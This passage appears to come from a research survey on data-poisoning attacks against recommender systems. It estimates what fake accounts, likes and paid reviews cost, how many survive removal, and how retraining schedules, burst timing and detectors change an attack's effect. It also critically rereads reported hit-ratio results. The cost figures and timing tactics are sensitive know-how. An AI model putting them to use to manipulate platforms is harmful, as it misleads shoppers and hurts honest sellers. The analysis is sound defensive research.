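If the recommender learns from clicks, views or likes, activity is almost free. According to the index's methodology page, which cites an earlier round of the NATO experiment, €10 buys 90,000 views, 10,000 likes or 200 comments. At that rate, 50 likes cost 5 cents, a reasonable value of $m$ for a profile that interacts with 50 items. In the 2025 round, €10 bought 156,000 views on X.

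A poisoning attack might cost somewhat more than this. Sellers of fake likes offer a set number of likes on one post, from whichever accounts they have. An attacker needs the same account to interact with both the target and particular filler items, so they would have to place a special order or run the accounts themselves.

Purchases are far more expensive. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) studied sellers who recruit Amazon customers through private Facebook groups. The customer buys the product, leaves a five-star review and gets a refund through PayPal. About 15% of the products also came with a commission, which averaged $6.24. The sellers asked for customers in the US who had written reviews before.

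For a seller promoting its own product, much of the money comes back. The cost of one such review is

$$P\,(1-\lambda+\tau+F+c)+\text{commission},$$

where $P$ is the product's price, $\lambda$ is the seller's gross margin as a share of the price, $\tau$ is sales tax, $F$ is the PayPal fee and $c$ is Amazon's cut of the sale. He and colleagues use a tax rate of 6.56%, a PayPal fee of 2.9% and an Amazon cut of 8% or 15%. The median product in their sample cost $24. With a 50% margin, an 8% cut and no commission, one review would cost the seller about $16.

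This formula covers only the target item. A fake profile also needs filler items, and the attacker pays the full price plus tax for any that other sellers make. An attacker trying to demote a competitor's product also pays the full price plus tax for that product. He et al. give this cost as one reason why fake negative reviews of rivals' products are probably rare.

Amazon's *Community Guidelines* require a customer to have spent $50 on a credit or debit card in the past 12 months before leaving a review or a star rating. An account that buys the attacker's $24 product and a $26 filler item just meets the requirement. Without a PayPal fee, the product costs the attacker about $15.50 and the filler item $27.70 with tax, so $m$ is about $43. If the recommender trains on purchases alone, the $50 rule doesn't matter and the attacker could choose a cheaper filler item. Returning the filler item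 might also save money, if the platform still counts a returned purchase as a sign of interest.

Prices for paid reviews suggest that this estimate is the right order of magnitude. According to the marketing agency beBOLD Digital, a website that Amazon sued in 2026 advertised verified reviews for $30 each, or $25 in orders of more than 100, and ratings without text from $18. In *Amazon's Claimed to Shut Down Fake Review Brokers But They Didn't*, the seller blog EcomCrew reports that it paid a broker $5 plus the cost of the product and got five-star reviews within a few days. Which?'s *How a thriving fake review industry is gaming Amazon Marketplace* describes an undercover test a few years ago, when reviews were cheaper, at about £13 each or £8 in packages of 1,000. Osborne's *Five Stars Only* (2026) found that the trade in Amazon and Google reviews continues "in plain sight", often through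 Facebook.

Paying real customers would also let the attacker skip the verification step, because their accounts already meet the spending rule. The accounts contain genuine purchases, which work as filler items even though the attacker can't choose them. These aren't strictly fake profiles, since the attacker doesn't control the accounts, but the recommender would learn from the paid purchases in the same way.

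### How many accounts survive

The NATO experiment gives the most direct evidence on survival. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues bought likes, comments, shares, views and followers for their own posts from ten commercial providers and identified 30,011 accounts that delivered them. They counted how much of the engagement was still online four weeks after the purchase and how many of the accounts still existed after five weeks.

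| Platform | Accounts remaining after five weeks | Engagement remaining after four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 96% | 68% or 83% |
| Instagram | 78% | 84% |
| Facebook | 61% | 79% |
| YouTube | 45% | 56% |
| Bluesky | 45% | 100% |
| X | 18% | 43% |
| VKontakte | 4% | 70% |

(The experiment's text and table give different engagement figures for TikTok.)

On average, the platforms removed about half the accounts, up from 13% in 2024. Since cost is inversely proportional to $s$, a fall in survival from 87% to 50% makes the same attack about 1.7 times as expensive. A threat model that was realistic two years ago could therefore assume more accounts than an attacker can afford now. The average gives each platform equal weight, though, and the differences between platforms are larger than the change over time. An attacker would have to create more than five times as many accounts on X as on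 TikTok to have the same number left after five weeks.

The two columns also show that deleting an account doesn't always remove its engagement. VKontakte deleted 96% of the accounts, but 70% of their engagement remained. For a poisoner, the interactions matter more than the accounts. Deleting an account doesn't weaken the attack if the platform still trains on its clicks, and dropping those clicks from the training data stops the attack even if the account stays. Neither column shows which interactions the platform trains on.

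These rates could be too high or too low for a poisoning attack. They leave out accounts that the platform blocked before they could deliver the order. But the accounts belonged to vendors who used them for many customers, and someone who prepares accounts for a single attack might keep them longer.

The accounts that survive the first few weeks may be the hardest to catch. After five weeks, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues reported a sample of the fake accounts to each platform. Five days later, X had removed only 2.5% of those reported, although its own systems had already removed 82% of the original accounts. No platform removed more than a quarter of the reported accounts. Survival probably falls quickly at first and then more slowly, so extrapolating from the first week would underestimate long-term survival.

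None of the seven platforms is a shop. For Amazon, the closest evidence is from He and colleagues, who found that the company eventually deleted roughly half the reviews of products whose sellers were buying fake ones. Those products also had genuine reviews, and the researchers couldn't tell exactly which ones were fake, so this figure isn't a survival rate for fake reviews. On average, the deletions came more than 100 days after the review was posted, and the model may have retrained by then.

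### Why removal totals don't give the survival rate

Platforms tend to publish how much they removed. Amazon (2024) reported blocking more than 250 million suspected fake reviews in 2023, and the company later reported more than 275 million for 2024 and "hundreds of millions" for 2025. Calculating a survival rate also requires the number of fake reviews that got through, which Amazon doesn't report. It caught about 96% in 2024 if it missed 10 million, but only half if it missed 275 million.

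The increase from 250 million to 275 million is equally hard to interpret. Amazon may have got better at detecting fake reviews, or people may have submitted more of them. Some of the suspected fakes may also have been genuine.

The totals also count reviews, while the cost model requires the number of accounts. A thousand blocked reviews could come from a thousand accounts or from ten. Amazon blocks these reviews before they appear in the store, but that doesn't show whether it also ignores the accounts' purchases and clicks. An account whose reviews are all blocked could still influence a recommender that trains on purchases.

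Totals for fake accounts have the same problem, and some platforms don't publish them. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues note that Meta reports removals for Facebook but not Instagram, and that X published no new figures during their study. To estimate $s$ properly, someone has to create or buy a known number of accounts and count how many remain, as Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues did.

### What the total comes to

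The next table shows the formula's results for three sizes of attack, assuming Amazon's verification price of $0.12 and a survival rate of 50%. Activity costs $0.05 per account for clicks and $43.20 for the two purchases described above. The survival rate is a guess for any shop, so the results are mainly useful for comparing the columns.

| Profiles needed at training time | Clicks, 90% of verifications work | Clicks, 21% work | Purchases, 90% work | Purchases, 21% work |
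|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | $183 | $621 | $43,300 | $43,800 |
| 10,000 | $3,670 | $12,400 | $867,000 | $875,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $367,000 | $1.24 million | $86.7 million | $87.5 million |

If clicks cost 5 cents per account, verification makes up 73% of the total cost with a provider where most attempts work and 92% with one where most fail. The total is more than three times as high with the worse provider. At this click price, the Cambridge index covers most of the attacker's costs, and almost anyone could afford an attack with 500 profiles.

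When the fake accounts make purchases, verification is about 0.3% of the total cost, and using the worse provider adds only 1%. Cheap accounts are therefore weak evidence that an attack is cheap, unless the recommender learns from behaviour that is also cheap to fake. Paying real customers $25 each, with the same survival rate, would bring the cost of 500 profiles down to $25,000, which is still more than 100 times the lowest figure for clicks.

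The cost also depends on profile length. Huang and Li's single-account attack, described in the previous section, used up to 50 items. If each item were a $24 purchase, one account would cost about $1,270, which a small seller could easily afford. But 500 surviving profiles of that length would cost nearly $1.3 million. Many attack papers limit only the number of profiles, which leaves out most of the budget when a shop trains its recommender on purchases.

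### Limits on speed

Platforms can also slow an attacker down in ways that the formula doesn't capture. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues built software to register accounts automatically. It worked on TikTok and YouTube without having to pass a CAPTCHA. On X and Instagram it usually had to pass one, often with the help of a paid solving service. Facebook and Bluesky suspended the automated accounts immediately. When the researchers created accounts by hand, TikTok temporarily restricted registration by phone and YouTube asked for additional verification. Platforms can also ban the IP address behind a failed registration, according to one of the Cambridge researchers.

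Suppose an attacker registers 1,000 accounts a day and half survive. Getting 500 profiles would then take one day, and 10,000 would take 20 days. A million would take about five and a half years, and by then the platform would have removed many of the early ones. Only an organization that can register accounts in parallel at very large scale could get a million before that happens. Police linked the network raided in Latvia to almost 50 million fake accounts, which shows that such organizations exist.

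Amazon also limits what an account can do once it is open. It warns in its guidelines that it may restrict reviewing if it sees unusual behaviour, and a customer whose review is rejected or removed can't review that product again. Amazon KDP, the company's self-publishing service, tells authors that checks on a new review can take a few days. Amazon's detection models use connections between accounts, sign-in activity and review history, so 1,000 new accounts that share payment cards and buy the same two products would probably attract attention. Spreading the purchases over several months would make them less conspicuous but give Amazon more time to find the accounts.

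### Whether the attack would pay

An expensive attack can still be worthwhile if it earns more than it costs. In *Attacking Recommender Systems*, Hurley, O'Mahony and Silvestre (2007) set up an early framework for measuring an attacker's gains, minus the financial cost of the attack, as the number of inserted ratings grows. They concluded that third parties could profit even when they had to pay to insert ratings.

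That conclusion is nearly 20 years old, and it depends on what a rating costs and what a recommendation earns. Figures from He and colleagues allow a rough update. A seller with a $24 product, a 50% margin and an 8% Amazon cut earns about $10 on each additional sale. With the better provider in the table above, each surviving profile costs $0.37 with clicks and $87 with purchases. To break even, the attack needs one additional sale for every 27 surviving profiles with clicks, or almost nine additional sales per surviving profile with purchases.

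Whether this is achievable depends on how many people each profile reaches. In Fang and colleagues' 2020 test on Amazon music, each profile reached about 14 people. At that rate, a click-based attack would pay for itself if about one in 385 of the people reached bought the product, while a purchase-based attack would need about 60% of them to buy. In Huang and colleagues' test on MovieLens 1M, the attack reached only about one person for every six profiles, so even a click-based attack would need more than one in five of the people reached to buy. Hurley and colleagues' conclusion therefore still looks plausible when signals are cheap to fake and the attack is effective, but much less so for a shop that learns from purchases.

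This comparison leaves out fake reviews' direct effect on shoppers, which may matter more to sellers than the recommender does. He and colleagues calculated that a seller with a high margin may need only about one additional sale to pay for a fake review, and they found that buying reviews significantly improved sales rank. A seller could therefore buy reviews for their direct effect alone and influence the recommender as a side effect. The extra cost of the poisoning would then be close to zero, although the reviews wouldn't follow the optimized patterns in attack papers.

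It also leaves out legal penalties. In October 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission introduced rules against buying and selling fake reviews, with penalties of up to almost $52,000 per violation, according to the UCLA Anderson Review. If the regulator imposed the maximum penalty for one purchased review in 1,000, the average cost per review would rise by about $52, more than the attacker spends on the purchases. But many sellers may be hard for an American regulator to reach. He and colleagues found US trademark records for the sellers of about 70% of the products in their sample, and 84% of those products came from sellers in China.

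## Checking whether the fake data would reach a retrained model in time

Fake accounts help an attacker only if the recommender learns from them. Most experiments guarantee this by training the recommender once, from scratch, on data that already includes every fake profile.

A working platform trains again and again, often without starting over. The single minimization that gave $\theta^*$ then becomes a series of steps,

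$$\theta_t=\text{Update}\left(\theta_{t-1},\;D_t\cup\hat D_t\right),$$

where $D_t$ is the real data selected for update $t$ and $\hat D_t$ is whatever fake data got that far. The attack's success now also depends on when the fake data arrive and how quickly later updates wear away their effect.

### How often platforms train

*Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) is an early public account of near-real-time training. It describes a ByteDance system that sends new user and item vectors to the live service every few minutes and updates the rest of the network daily. Some newer systems are faster. The *Sona Technical Report* (2026) describes a Yandex Music model that gets new weights every ten minutes. *Memory Layer* (Na, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes how Instagram Reels cut the time for a fresh item vector to reach the live service from about five minutes to 20 seconds. That figure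 covers only part of the model, so a fake click would not necessarily change other people's recommendations in 20 seconds.

Other large platforms train their models every day. *GenPage* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a new homepage model at Netflix that continues training each day from the previous day's version, with an occasional larger training run. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes a YouTube model that trains continuously on about 250 million examples a day. The *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) describes daily updates based on the same day's user activity.

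Many companies are slower. Senior team leaders at European companies with millions of users told Lubitzsch, de Rijke and Schelter (*ERASE*, 2026) that data deletions take effect only at the next weekly or monthly retraining, which can itself take a day.

| System | Updates to the live model | Data used |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram Reels, early ranking stage | Item vectors in about 20 seconds | Live stream |
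| ByteDance's Monolith (2022) | User and item vectors every few minutes, the rest daily | Live stream |
| Yandex Music's Sona | Every 10 minutes | Live stream, after initial training on several weeks of data |
| YouTube's PLUM | Continuous training | Recent and older data |
| Netflix's GenPage | Daily | Latest day plus a sample of older data |
| European companies interviewed | Weekly or monthly | Not stated |

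Published schedules probably overstate how often platforms retrain their models, since a company is more likely to write a paper about a fast system than a slow one. *When to Retrain* (2026) cites industrial reports of retraining pipelines that take hours to days and run on fixed schedules. If a platform hasn't disclosed its schedule, it makes sense to test an attack under both daily and monthly retraining.

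### From a new account to the model

The Sona report documents most of the path, so we can follow a fake listener along it:

1. The attacker opens an account and plays some tracks, including the target. The platform logs each play, skip and like.
2. Software groups these events into sessions, using a window of at least 15 minutes.
3. Filters drop traffic that looks like fraud or bots. Another filter limits the influence of very short histories.
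4. The system turns the remaining sessions into training examples.
5. The model trains on them, and the new weights go live. Half of all events complete the trip within 45 minutes and 99% within an hour.
6. The platform may later discover the account and remove it.

On this schedule, a fake account needs to last only about an hour to influence the model. Even if the platform removes half of the fake accounts every ten days, 99.7% remain after an hour. The 50% survival rate in the earlier cost table would then be far too low for accounts that pass the filters, and the attack would cost about half as much. The filters in step 3 matter much more than later removals.

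Step 4 may be a bigger obstacle, and attack papers rarely model it. The part of Sona that proposes tracks learns from tracks that the recommender served and the listener responded to well. If a fake listener searches for the target and plays it, the play enters that account's history but doesn't become an example of a good recommendation. The attacker has to wait until the recommender serves the target to a fake account, which is unlikely for an obscure track. Netflix's model likewise learns from titles that appeared on the homepage. But in the usual experiment, attackers can add any item to a fake profile, and the recommender trains on it as if a real user had chosen it.

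This doesn't shut the attacker out completely. Sona also learns to copy the scores of a larger "teacher" model, which is first trained to predict every next event in a listener's history. That history apparently includes tracks the listener chose without a recommendation.

Rules for selecting training data can also help an attacker. Monolith gives no vector to a user or item that appears too rarely, so a fake account with a few clicks may never get one, but fake clicks can also push an obscure target item over the minimum. YouTube's PLUM samples its examples according to a reward for each click, and trains on less than a tenth as many examples as the older model. Random sampling would leave the attacker's share of the data unchanged, but sampling by reward could increase it if the fake accounts imitate satisfied viewers well.

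### A steady stream or a burst

Suppose an attacker opens 100 accounts a day and the platform removes half of the remaining ones every 10 days. The stock of live accounts grows until removals match new accounts, at

$$100\times\frac{10}{\ln 2}\approx 1{,}440.$$

An eighth of the accounts last at least 30 days, so about 1,260 of the 1,440 are less than 30 days old. This removal rate is fairly high. It leaves 9% of accounts after five weeks, which is between the figures for VKontakte and X in the NATO experiment.

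The attacker could instead open a month's worth of accounts, 3,000, in one day.

| Days since the start | Live accounts, 100 a day | Live accounts, one-day burst |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3,000 |
| 10 | 720 | 1,500 |
| 20 | 1,080 | 750 |
| 30 | 1,260 | 375 |

If the platform trains once a month and the attacker knows the date, a burst just before training gives more than twice as many profiles as the steady stream. If the attacker doesn't know the date, anywhere from 375 to 3,000 accounts may be left when training starts, and the average is again about 1,260. A stream that has been running for some time gives roughly the same number whatever the date.

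Daily training on recent data favours bursts much more strongly. Say each fake account leaves 50 interactions on its first day, and real users leave a million a day. The steady stream supplies 0.5% of each day's data. The burst supplies 13% of one day's data and then nothing, although over a 30-day window its share is also 0.5%. For the same reason, an attacker who wants 1% of the training data needs about 200 accounts if the model trains on a single day, but about 6,100 if it trains on 30 days. A fake-user fraction from a paper therefore has to refer to the data in one update, not to everyone registered on the platform. (A sudden burst is also easier to notice.)

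### What removing an account undoes

So far we have assumed that when the platform removes an account, it also deletes the account's past activity from future training data. The next table shows how many fake profiles from the steady stream end up in the training data with and without that deletion, if each account acts only on its first day and the attack has run for the whole window.

| Training window | Past activity deleted | Past activity kept |
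|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 97 | 100 |
| 30 days | 1,260 | 3,000 |
| 1 year | 1,440 | 36,500 |

Deleting past activity makes almost no difference for a model that trains on the latest day, but a 25-fold difference for one that trains on a year. The same platform can have both kinds of model. Sona's live model trains on the incoming stream, but its teacher model initially trained on a year of logs.

Accounts can also act more than once. If each of the 1,440 surviving accounts in the steady stream clicked on 50 items every day, a one-day window would include all of them. At the earlier price of 5 cents for 50 clicks, that would cost about $72 a day.

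Deleting the logs changes only future training. A model that continues from yesterday's weights has already learned from the fake clicks, and the deletion doesn't reverse that. Retraining from scratch without those logs does reverse it, but systems that update quickly may rarely retrain this way. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (2025) describes a workflow with local updates within the hour and a full synchronization every hour, but full retraining only over days or weeks, for example when engineers change the architecture. A platform with a fast update schedule can therefore take much longer to remove the influence of fake accounts than it took to learn from them.

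Even full retraining without the fake accounts may not return the target to its old position if real users have since started clicking on it, because their clicks stay in the data. *TRU* (2026) retrained two recommenders on Amazon clothing data after deleting some ordinary users. The items those users had interacted with appeared in top-20 lists only 12% and 18% less often, because other users supplied over 90% of the interactions with most of them. An obscure target would probably fall further, since the fake accounts supply most of its activity, unless the attack has also drawn real users to it.

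### How quickly the effect fades

A simple model shows what frequent training does to a burst. Suppose each daily update moves the recommender a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards what that day's data imply. The effect of a one-day burst, $k$ days later, is then proportional to

$$\eta\,(1-\eta)^k.$$

With $\eta=0.5$, the model takes on half the effect immediately, but only 3% of the full effect is left four days later. With $\eta=0.1$, it takes on 10% immediately, and 6.6% is left after four days. The total effect over time is the same for any $\eta$, but a higher $\eta$ concentrates it in fewer days. The attacker may well prefer this, because a short, strong push can get the target into the top ten recommendations, where real users see it, while a long, weak one may never do so.

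The effect of the fake data won't fade this evenly in real models. Fresh data correct the target's position only if they include the target, and few real users interact with an obscure item. In Monolith, for example, only a small share of the item and user vectors change in any short period. Some models counteract this. Netflix's model, for example, also trains on randomly chosen titles as examples of what not to recommend, which pulls down titles that rarely appear on the homepage. An obscure target should lose its position sooner in such a system.

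No study seems to have followed fake users through a series of recommender updates. The closest experiment is in *Neighborhood-Aware Unlearning for Generative Recommendation* (Lubitzsch, Tang and colleagues, 2026). They poisoned a generative recommender with 1% fake users in a bandwagon attack that promoted one target item. They then either retrained it from scratch without the fake users or briefly continued training on clean data alone. The table shows how far the target's HR@10 was from its value in the retrained model, averaged over three targets and five runs.

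| Amazon data | HR@10 after full retraining | Gap before any repair | Gap after brief clean training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | 0.07% | 0.90 points | 0.77 points |
| Sports | 0.14% | 0.17 points | 0.28 points |
| Toys | 0.07% | 0.22 points | 0.82 points |

Clean training barely helped on the beauty data, where the change was much smaller than the variation between runs, and the gap grew on the other two datasets. These results suggest that a little fresh data doesn't remove an attack's effect, but they don't show how long the effect would last on a live platform. The clean training was probably very short, since this step took 0.3 seconds in the paper's other scenario, compared with nearly five hours for full retraining. Training on a day of new data from a large service would change the model far more.

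The paper's own repair method, which needs a list of the fake interactions, reduced the gaps to 0.08, 0.14 and 0.07 points within seconds. Those gaps are almost identical to the hit ratios after full retraining, as they would be if the repaired model had stopped recommending the target. That would hurt an honest seller. In principle, an attacker could exploit it by promoting a rival's product so clumsily that the platform notices and cleans up. Repeated repairs can also cause problems. In ERASE benchmark tests, which remove small batches one after another, general-purpose methods became unreliable, especially on recurrent and attention-based models.

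Research on image models gives some idea of longer sequences, though only by analogy. *Nightshade* (2023) poisoned an image generator with 500 samples, then continued training it on clean images. After 200,000 clean images, the attack still worked 84% of the time. These images were selected at random, so most were presumably unrelated to the poisoned concept, much as most new clicks on a platform are unrelated to the target. *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) studied image classifiers with a hidden trigger. Poisoning several updates instead of one generally made the effect last longer after the attacker stopped, but with one training schedule the effect didn't last at all. The way a platform trains its model may therefore matter as much as the number of updates the attacker poisons.

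Frequent updates also let attackers work in stages, which a single training run doesn't. PoisonRec and CopyAttack, for example, learn from one batch before designing the next. They would get 12 rounds a year on a platform that retrains monthly, but about 24 a day with Sona's one-hour delay. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (2021) describes a two-stage attack on models other than recommenders. The attacker first feeds in data that make the model more sensitive without visible harm, and then a single update does the damage before a monitor can react.

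Researchers could test all this on a recommender by adapting a method that Liu and colleagues used for a different purpose. Liu and colleagues took seven days of advertising clicks in order, trained a model on the first five, and split the last two into 10, 50 or 100 pieces. The model made predictions for each piece before training on it. To study poisoning, researchers could add fake users to one piece, or a few to every piece, and record the target's hit ratio after each update. They could also delete the fake users' data halfway through and compare the result with full retraining.

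Their results also suggest that a platform could hold back new accounts' activity from training for a few hours to give its filters more time. Updating the model roughly every 30 minutes instead of every five hours raised its AUC only from 79.66% to 79.80%, so if recommenders behave similarly, the platform would lose very little accuracy.

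## Reading the reported success rates

Even if the fake data reach the model in time, the target item's reported rise can look dramatic or modest depending on how the paper expresses it. In one of Tang and colleagues' tests, the hit ratio for rarely visited venues started at 0.05% and rose to about 37 times that value, an increase of less than two percentage points.

Eight checks make results from different papers easier to compare:

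1. Find the target's hit ratio without an attack, on the same model and data.
2. Subtract it from the hit ratio after the attack to get the gain in percentage points.
3. Multiply the gain by the number of real users evaluated to get a number of people.
4. Note K, and whether any one of several targets counts as a hit.
5. Check how popular the targets were before the attack.
6. Check which users and items the researchers filtered out of the data.
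7. Look for the spread over repeated runs, and see whether the gain is larger.
8. Check whether a detector removed any fake accounts before training.

A reported hit ratio is easier to interpret alongside the average across all items. Every user's list has K places, so that average is K divided by the number of items, whatever the recommender does. With 50 places and 14,000 venues, it is 0.36%. Most items fall below this average because popular items take most of the places, so a typical target often has a hit ratio close to zero before the attack.

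### Obscure and popular targets

The earlier results for Tang and colleagues' WRMF-based attack covered only popular venues. Tang and colleagues also grouped the venues by number of check-ins and ran the same attack on each group. The table shows the results on a WRMF victim with about 13,100 real users.

| Popularity of the targets | HR@50 before | HR@50 after | After ÷ before | Gain | Additional users reached |
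|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% | 0.1014 | 0.1405 | 1.4 | 3.9 points | 510 |
| Next 20% | 0.0345 | 0.0590 | 1.7 | 2.5 points | 320 |
| Next 25% | 0.0070 | 0.0287 | 4.1 | 2.2 points | 280 |
| Bottom half | 0.0005 | 0.0183 | 37 | 1.8 points | 230 |

As the targets become less popular, the multiple grows but the gain shrinks. A paper that reported only multiples would suggest that obscure venues are the easiest to promote, although the attack reached more than twice as many additional people with popular venues. The multiple is also imprecise because the baseline of 0.0005 is rounded, so the true multiple could be anywhere from 33 to 41.

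The owner of an obscure venue might still be delighted, since the number of users who saw one of the five venues rose from about seven to about 240. But the attack only made obscure venues about as visible as average ones. Five average venues would together appear in at most 1.8% of lists, which is almost exactly what the attack achieved.

Tang and colleagues conclude that unpopular items are much harder to promote, which is true for five of their six victim models. The exception is NCF, where the gain was 1.6 points for the least popular venues and 0.8 points for the most popular.

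A user counts as a hit if any of the five targets appears in their list of 50. If no user saw more than one target, the average obscure venue reached 48 people, a hit ratio of about 0.4%. If the same users saw all five, each venue reached all 240. The paper doesn't report which case is closer to the truth. An attacker with only one venue to promote could aim all 131 accounts at it, and might do better than either figure.

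Tang and colleagues removed venues with fewer than 15 check-ins, so even the obscure targets had some history, and the results don't cover newly opened venues. They don't show how much the results by popularity varied across repeated runs, although a separate chart for popular targets shows the variation over four runs. They also ran the attack with no detector active, which may make it look stronger than it is. The fake users blended in with real ones in WRMF's map of users but looked suspicious in Mult-VAE's, and the researchers suggest that a platform that identified a few of them could look for others nearby.

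### A 580-fold increase

Fang and colleagues report in the abstract of their 2018 paper that 1% fake users can get a target item recommended to 580 times more people "in certain scenarios". The figure comes from unpopular items (those with at most five ratings) in Amazon's video data. The next table lists it with the paper's other main results for 1% fake users, which means 51 accounts on the video data and nine on MovieLens 100K.

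| Data and targets | HR@10, no attack | HR@10, random attack | HR@10, optimized attack | Additional users reached by optimized attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video, unpopular | 0.0001 | 0.0317 | 0.0576 | 292 |
| Video, randomly chosen | 0.0019 | 0.0377 | 0.0625 | 307 |
| MovieLens, unpopular | 0 | 0 | 0.0042 | 4 |
| MovieLens, randomly chosen | 0.0022 | 0.0030 | 0.0069 | 4 |

On the video data, the hit ratio rose about 580-fold for unpopular items and 33-fold for randomly chosen ones, yet the attack reached slightly more additional people with the randomly chosen items. The multiples differ so much only because the unpopular items started from a much lower hit ratio. Fang and colleagues compared ratios and concluded that the gain is more significant for unpopular items, whereas Tang and colleagues concluded the opposite from a similar pattern because they compared absolute gains.

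The 580 is also very sensitive to rounding. A hit ratio of 0.0001 among 5,073 users is half a person, which is possible because the paper averages over ten targets. After rounding, it could stand for anything from three to seven hits across all ten, so the true multiple could be anywhere from about 420 to 970. On MovieLens the baseline is zero and the multiple doesn't exist. (The headline result of *IndirectAD*, 1.14% against zero, has the same problem.)

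A gain of almost six points is still substantial. An average item in the video data appears in 0.09% of top-ten lists, and the attacked items appeared in 5.8%, so this attack raised obscure items far above the average. But the random attack alone increased the hit ratio about 317-fold, achieving 55% of the optimized attack's gain.

The main reason may be that items in the video data have so few ratings, 4.5 on average. When 1% of users are fake, they add 51 ratings to the target, which gives it more than ten times as many as the average item. On MovieLens, the same percentage adds nine ratings, which brings an unpopular film to at most 14, while the average film has 59.

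The multiple is even larger in the paper's black-box test, where the attacker designs the profiles for a graph-based recommender and the victim uses matrix factorization. With 1% fake users, the optimized attack raised the hit ratio for randomly chosen videos from 0.0001 to 0.4158, or about 4,000-fold. The random attack reached 0.4142, and with 5% fake users it did slightly better than the optimized one. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the attacks performed similarly. The experiment shows that this victim was very easy to poison, but not that optimized profiles transfer better than random ones. The optimized attack's hit ratio jumped from 0.034 to 0.416 when the share of fake users doubled from 0.5% to 1%. There may be a threshold at which the target suddenly enters many lists, or the model may be unstable. The paper doesn't report the spread over repeated runs, which would help distinguish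 these explanations.

Fang and colleagues did test what happens when a detector removes suspected fake users before training. These are their results for randomly chosen videos:

| Fake-user fraction | Fake users the detector missed | Gain without detector | Gain with detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 19% | 3.0 points | 0.6 points |
| 1% | 22% | 6.1 points | 1.9 points |
| 3% | 34% | 18.1 points | 10.2 points |
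| 5% | 50% | 29.5 points | 17.8 points |

With 1% fake users, the detector removed about two thirds of the gain. It was less effective against larger attacks because it missed a larger share of the fake accounts. It also flagged 7.3% of real users, or about 370 people, while catching about 40 fake ones. Few platforms would accept nine wrongly flagged customers for every fake account caught, although Fang and colleagues suggest that a platform could show flagged users popular items.

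The researchers trained the detector on 150 fake profiles from the same attack, an advantage that a real detector might lack. But it used only ratings, while a platform also has payment details, IP addresses and sign-in records.

### List length and repeated runs

The choice of K can reverse a comparison between attacks. *Towards Robust Recommendation* includes tests on CiaoDVD, a set of film ratings, with NeuMF as the victim:

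| Attack | HR@10 | HR@50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.0216 |
| Random | 0 | 0.9892 |
| Bandwagon | 0.9632 | 0.9784 |

The random attack looks almost perfect at K = 50, slightly better than the bandwagon attack, but has no effect at K = 10. It presumably pushed the target into the lower part of nearly everybody's list, where few people would scroll to it on a real site. The most relevant result for a given platform is the one with K closest to the number of items it displays at once.

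The same experiments also show why repeated runs matter. On MovieLens 1M, the random attack was supposed to promote the target, but HR@50 fell for three of the four victim models, including a drop from 0.0173 to 0.0109 on SGL. The random filler items might have helped the target's competitors, or the figures might vary this much between training runs. The table doesn't report the spread across runs, so a gain of half a percentage point in the same table would be equally hard to interpret.

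Repeating the training doesn't capture every source of variation. If all runs promote the same five items, they measure how much the result depends on the model's random starting point, but not how it would change with other targets. Fang and colleagues' average over ten targets is better in this respect, though a standard deviation across those targets would have shown whether a few easy ones produced most of the hits.

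### What filtering changes

Researchers often remove users with few interactions before an experiment, because recommenders can learn little from them. *Dataset Pruning in RecSys and ML* (Winter, 2025) measured how much data this removes. The thesis studied accuracy rather than attacks, but several of its datasets are also common in attack papers.

| Data | Users removed, minimum of 5 interactions | Users removed, minimum of 20 interactions |
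|---|---|---|
| Gowalla | 25% | 65% |
| Yelp | 86% | 98% |

The same filter can therefore remove a much larger share of users from one dataset than from another. Tang and colleagues' minimum of 15 check-ins probably removed around half of Gowalla's users, or more, since they also filtered the venues. The standard MovieLens datasets include only users with at least 20 ratings. When Winter applied that rule to an unfiltered MovieLens dataset, only 15% of the users remained.

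A hit ratio computed on filtered data covers only the users who remain. If the filter removes 65% of users and the attack wouldn't have reached any of them, a five-point gain among the rest is 1.75 points across all users. If the removed users were more vulnerable than the rest, the filtered result would understate the attack's effect.

Filtering also changes how easy the recommender is to attack. *How Dataset Characteristics Affect the Robustness of Collaborative Recommendation Models* (Deldjoo, Di Noia and colleagues, 2020) tested six rule-based attacks against three recommenders on many subsamples of three datasets, then used regression to see which properties of the data predicted the increase in hit ratio. Six properties explained more than 65% of the variation for each combination of dataset, attack and recommender. Attacks worked less well on denser data and on larger rating matrices,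 and better where there were more users per item.

Removing inactive users makes the data denser and leaves fewer users per item, and both should weaken an attack. It also makes the rating matrix smaller, which should strengthen the attack. *Multi-Step Adversarial Perturbations on Recommender Systems Embeddings* (2020) supports the effects of density and users per item but reports the opposite effect for size. Its attacks altered the model's parameters directly instead of adding fake users, so it is weaker evidence here. On balance, these correlations suggest that attacks look weaker on filtered data than on the complete data.

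The result also depends on which users the filter removes. *Assessing the Impact of a User-Item Collaborative Attack on Class of Users* (2019) found that inactive users resisted attacks better than active users on Yelp, but worse on MovieLens. Removing inactive users would therefore exaggerate the average effect on Yelp and understate it on MovieLens. To measure the effect of filtering, researchers would have to run the same attack, with the same number of fake accounts, on the filtered and complete versions of one dataset, and report the hit ratio separately for the users that the filter removes.

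### Spam from real sites

The attacks discussed so far are all simulations. Shrestha, Spezzano and Pera (2018), in *Who is Really Affected by Fraudulent Reviews?*, instead measured how suspected spam on Amazon and Yelp affects a recommender. They trained a matrix-factorization model once on all the ratings and once without those from users labelled as spammers, then compared the predictions.

On Yelp, a user counted as a spammer if they had at least one review in the site's list of suspicious reviews. Amazon has no such public list, so the labels there relied on helpfulness votes. A user counted as a spammer after giving a product four or five stars in a review with a helpfulness ratio of 0.4 or less.

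| Data | Users | Items | Spammers | Prediction shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon beauty | 167,725 | 29,004 | 3.3% | 0.122 |
| Amazon health | 311,636 | 39,539 | 4.1% | 0.047 |
| Yelp hotels | 5,027 | 72 | 14.9% | 0.150 |
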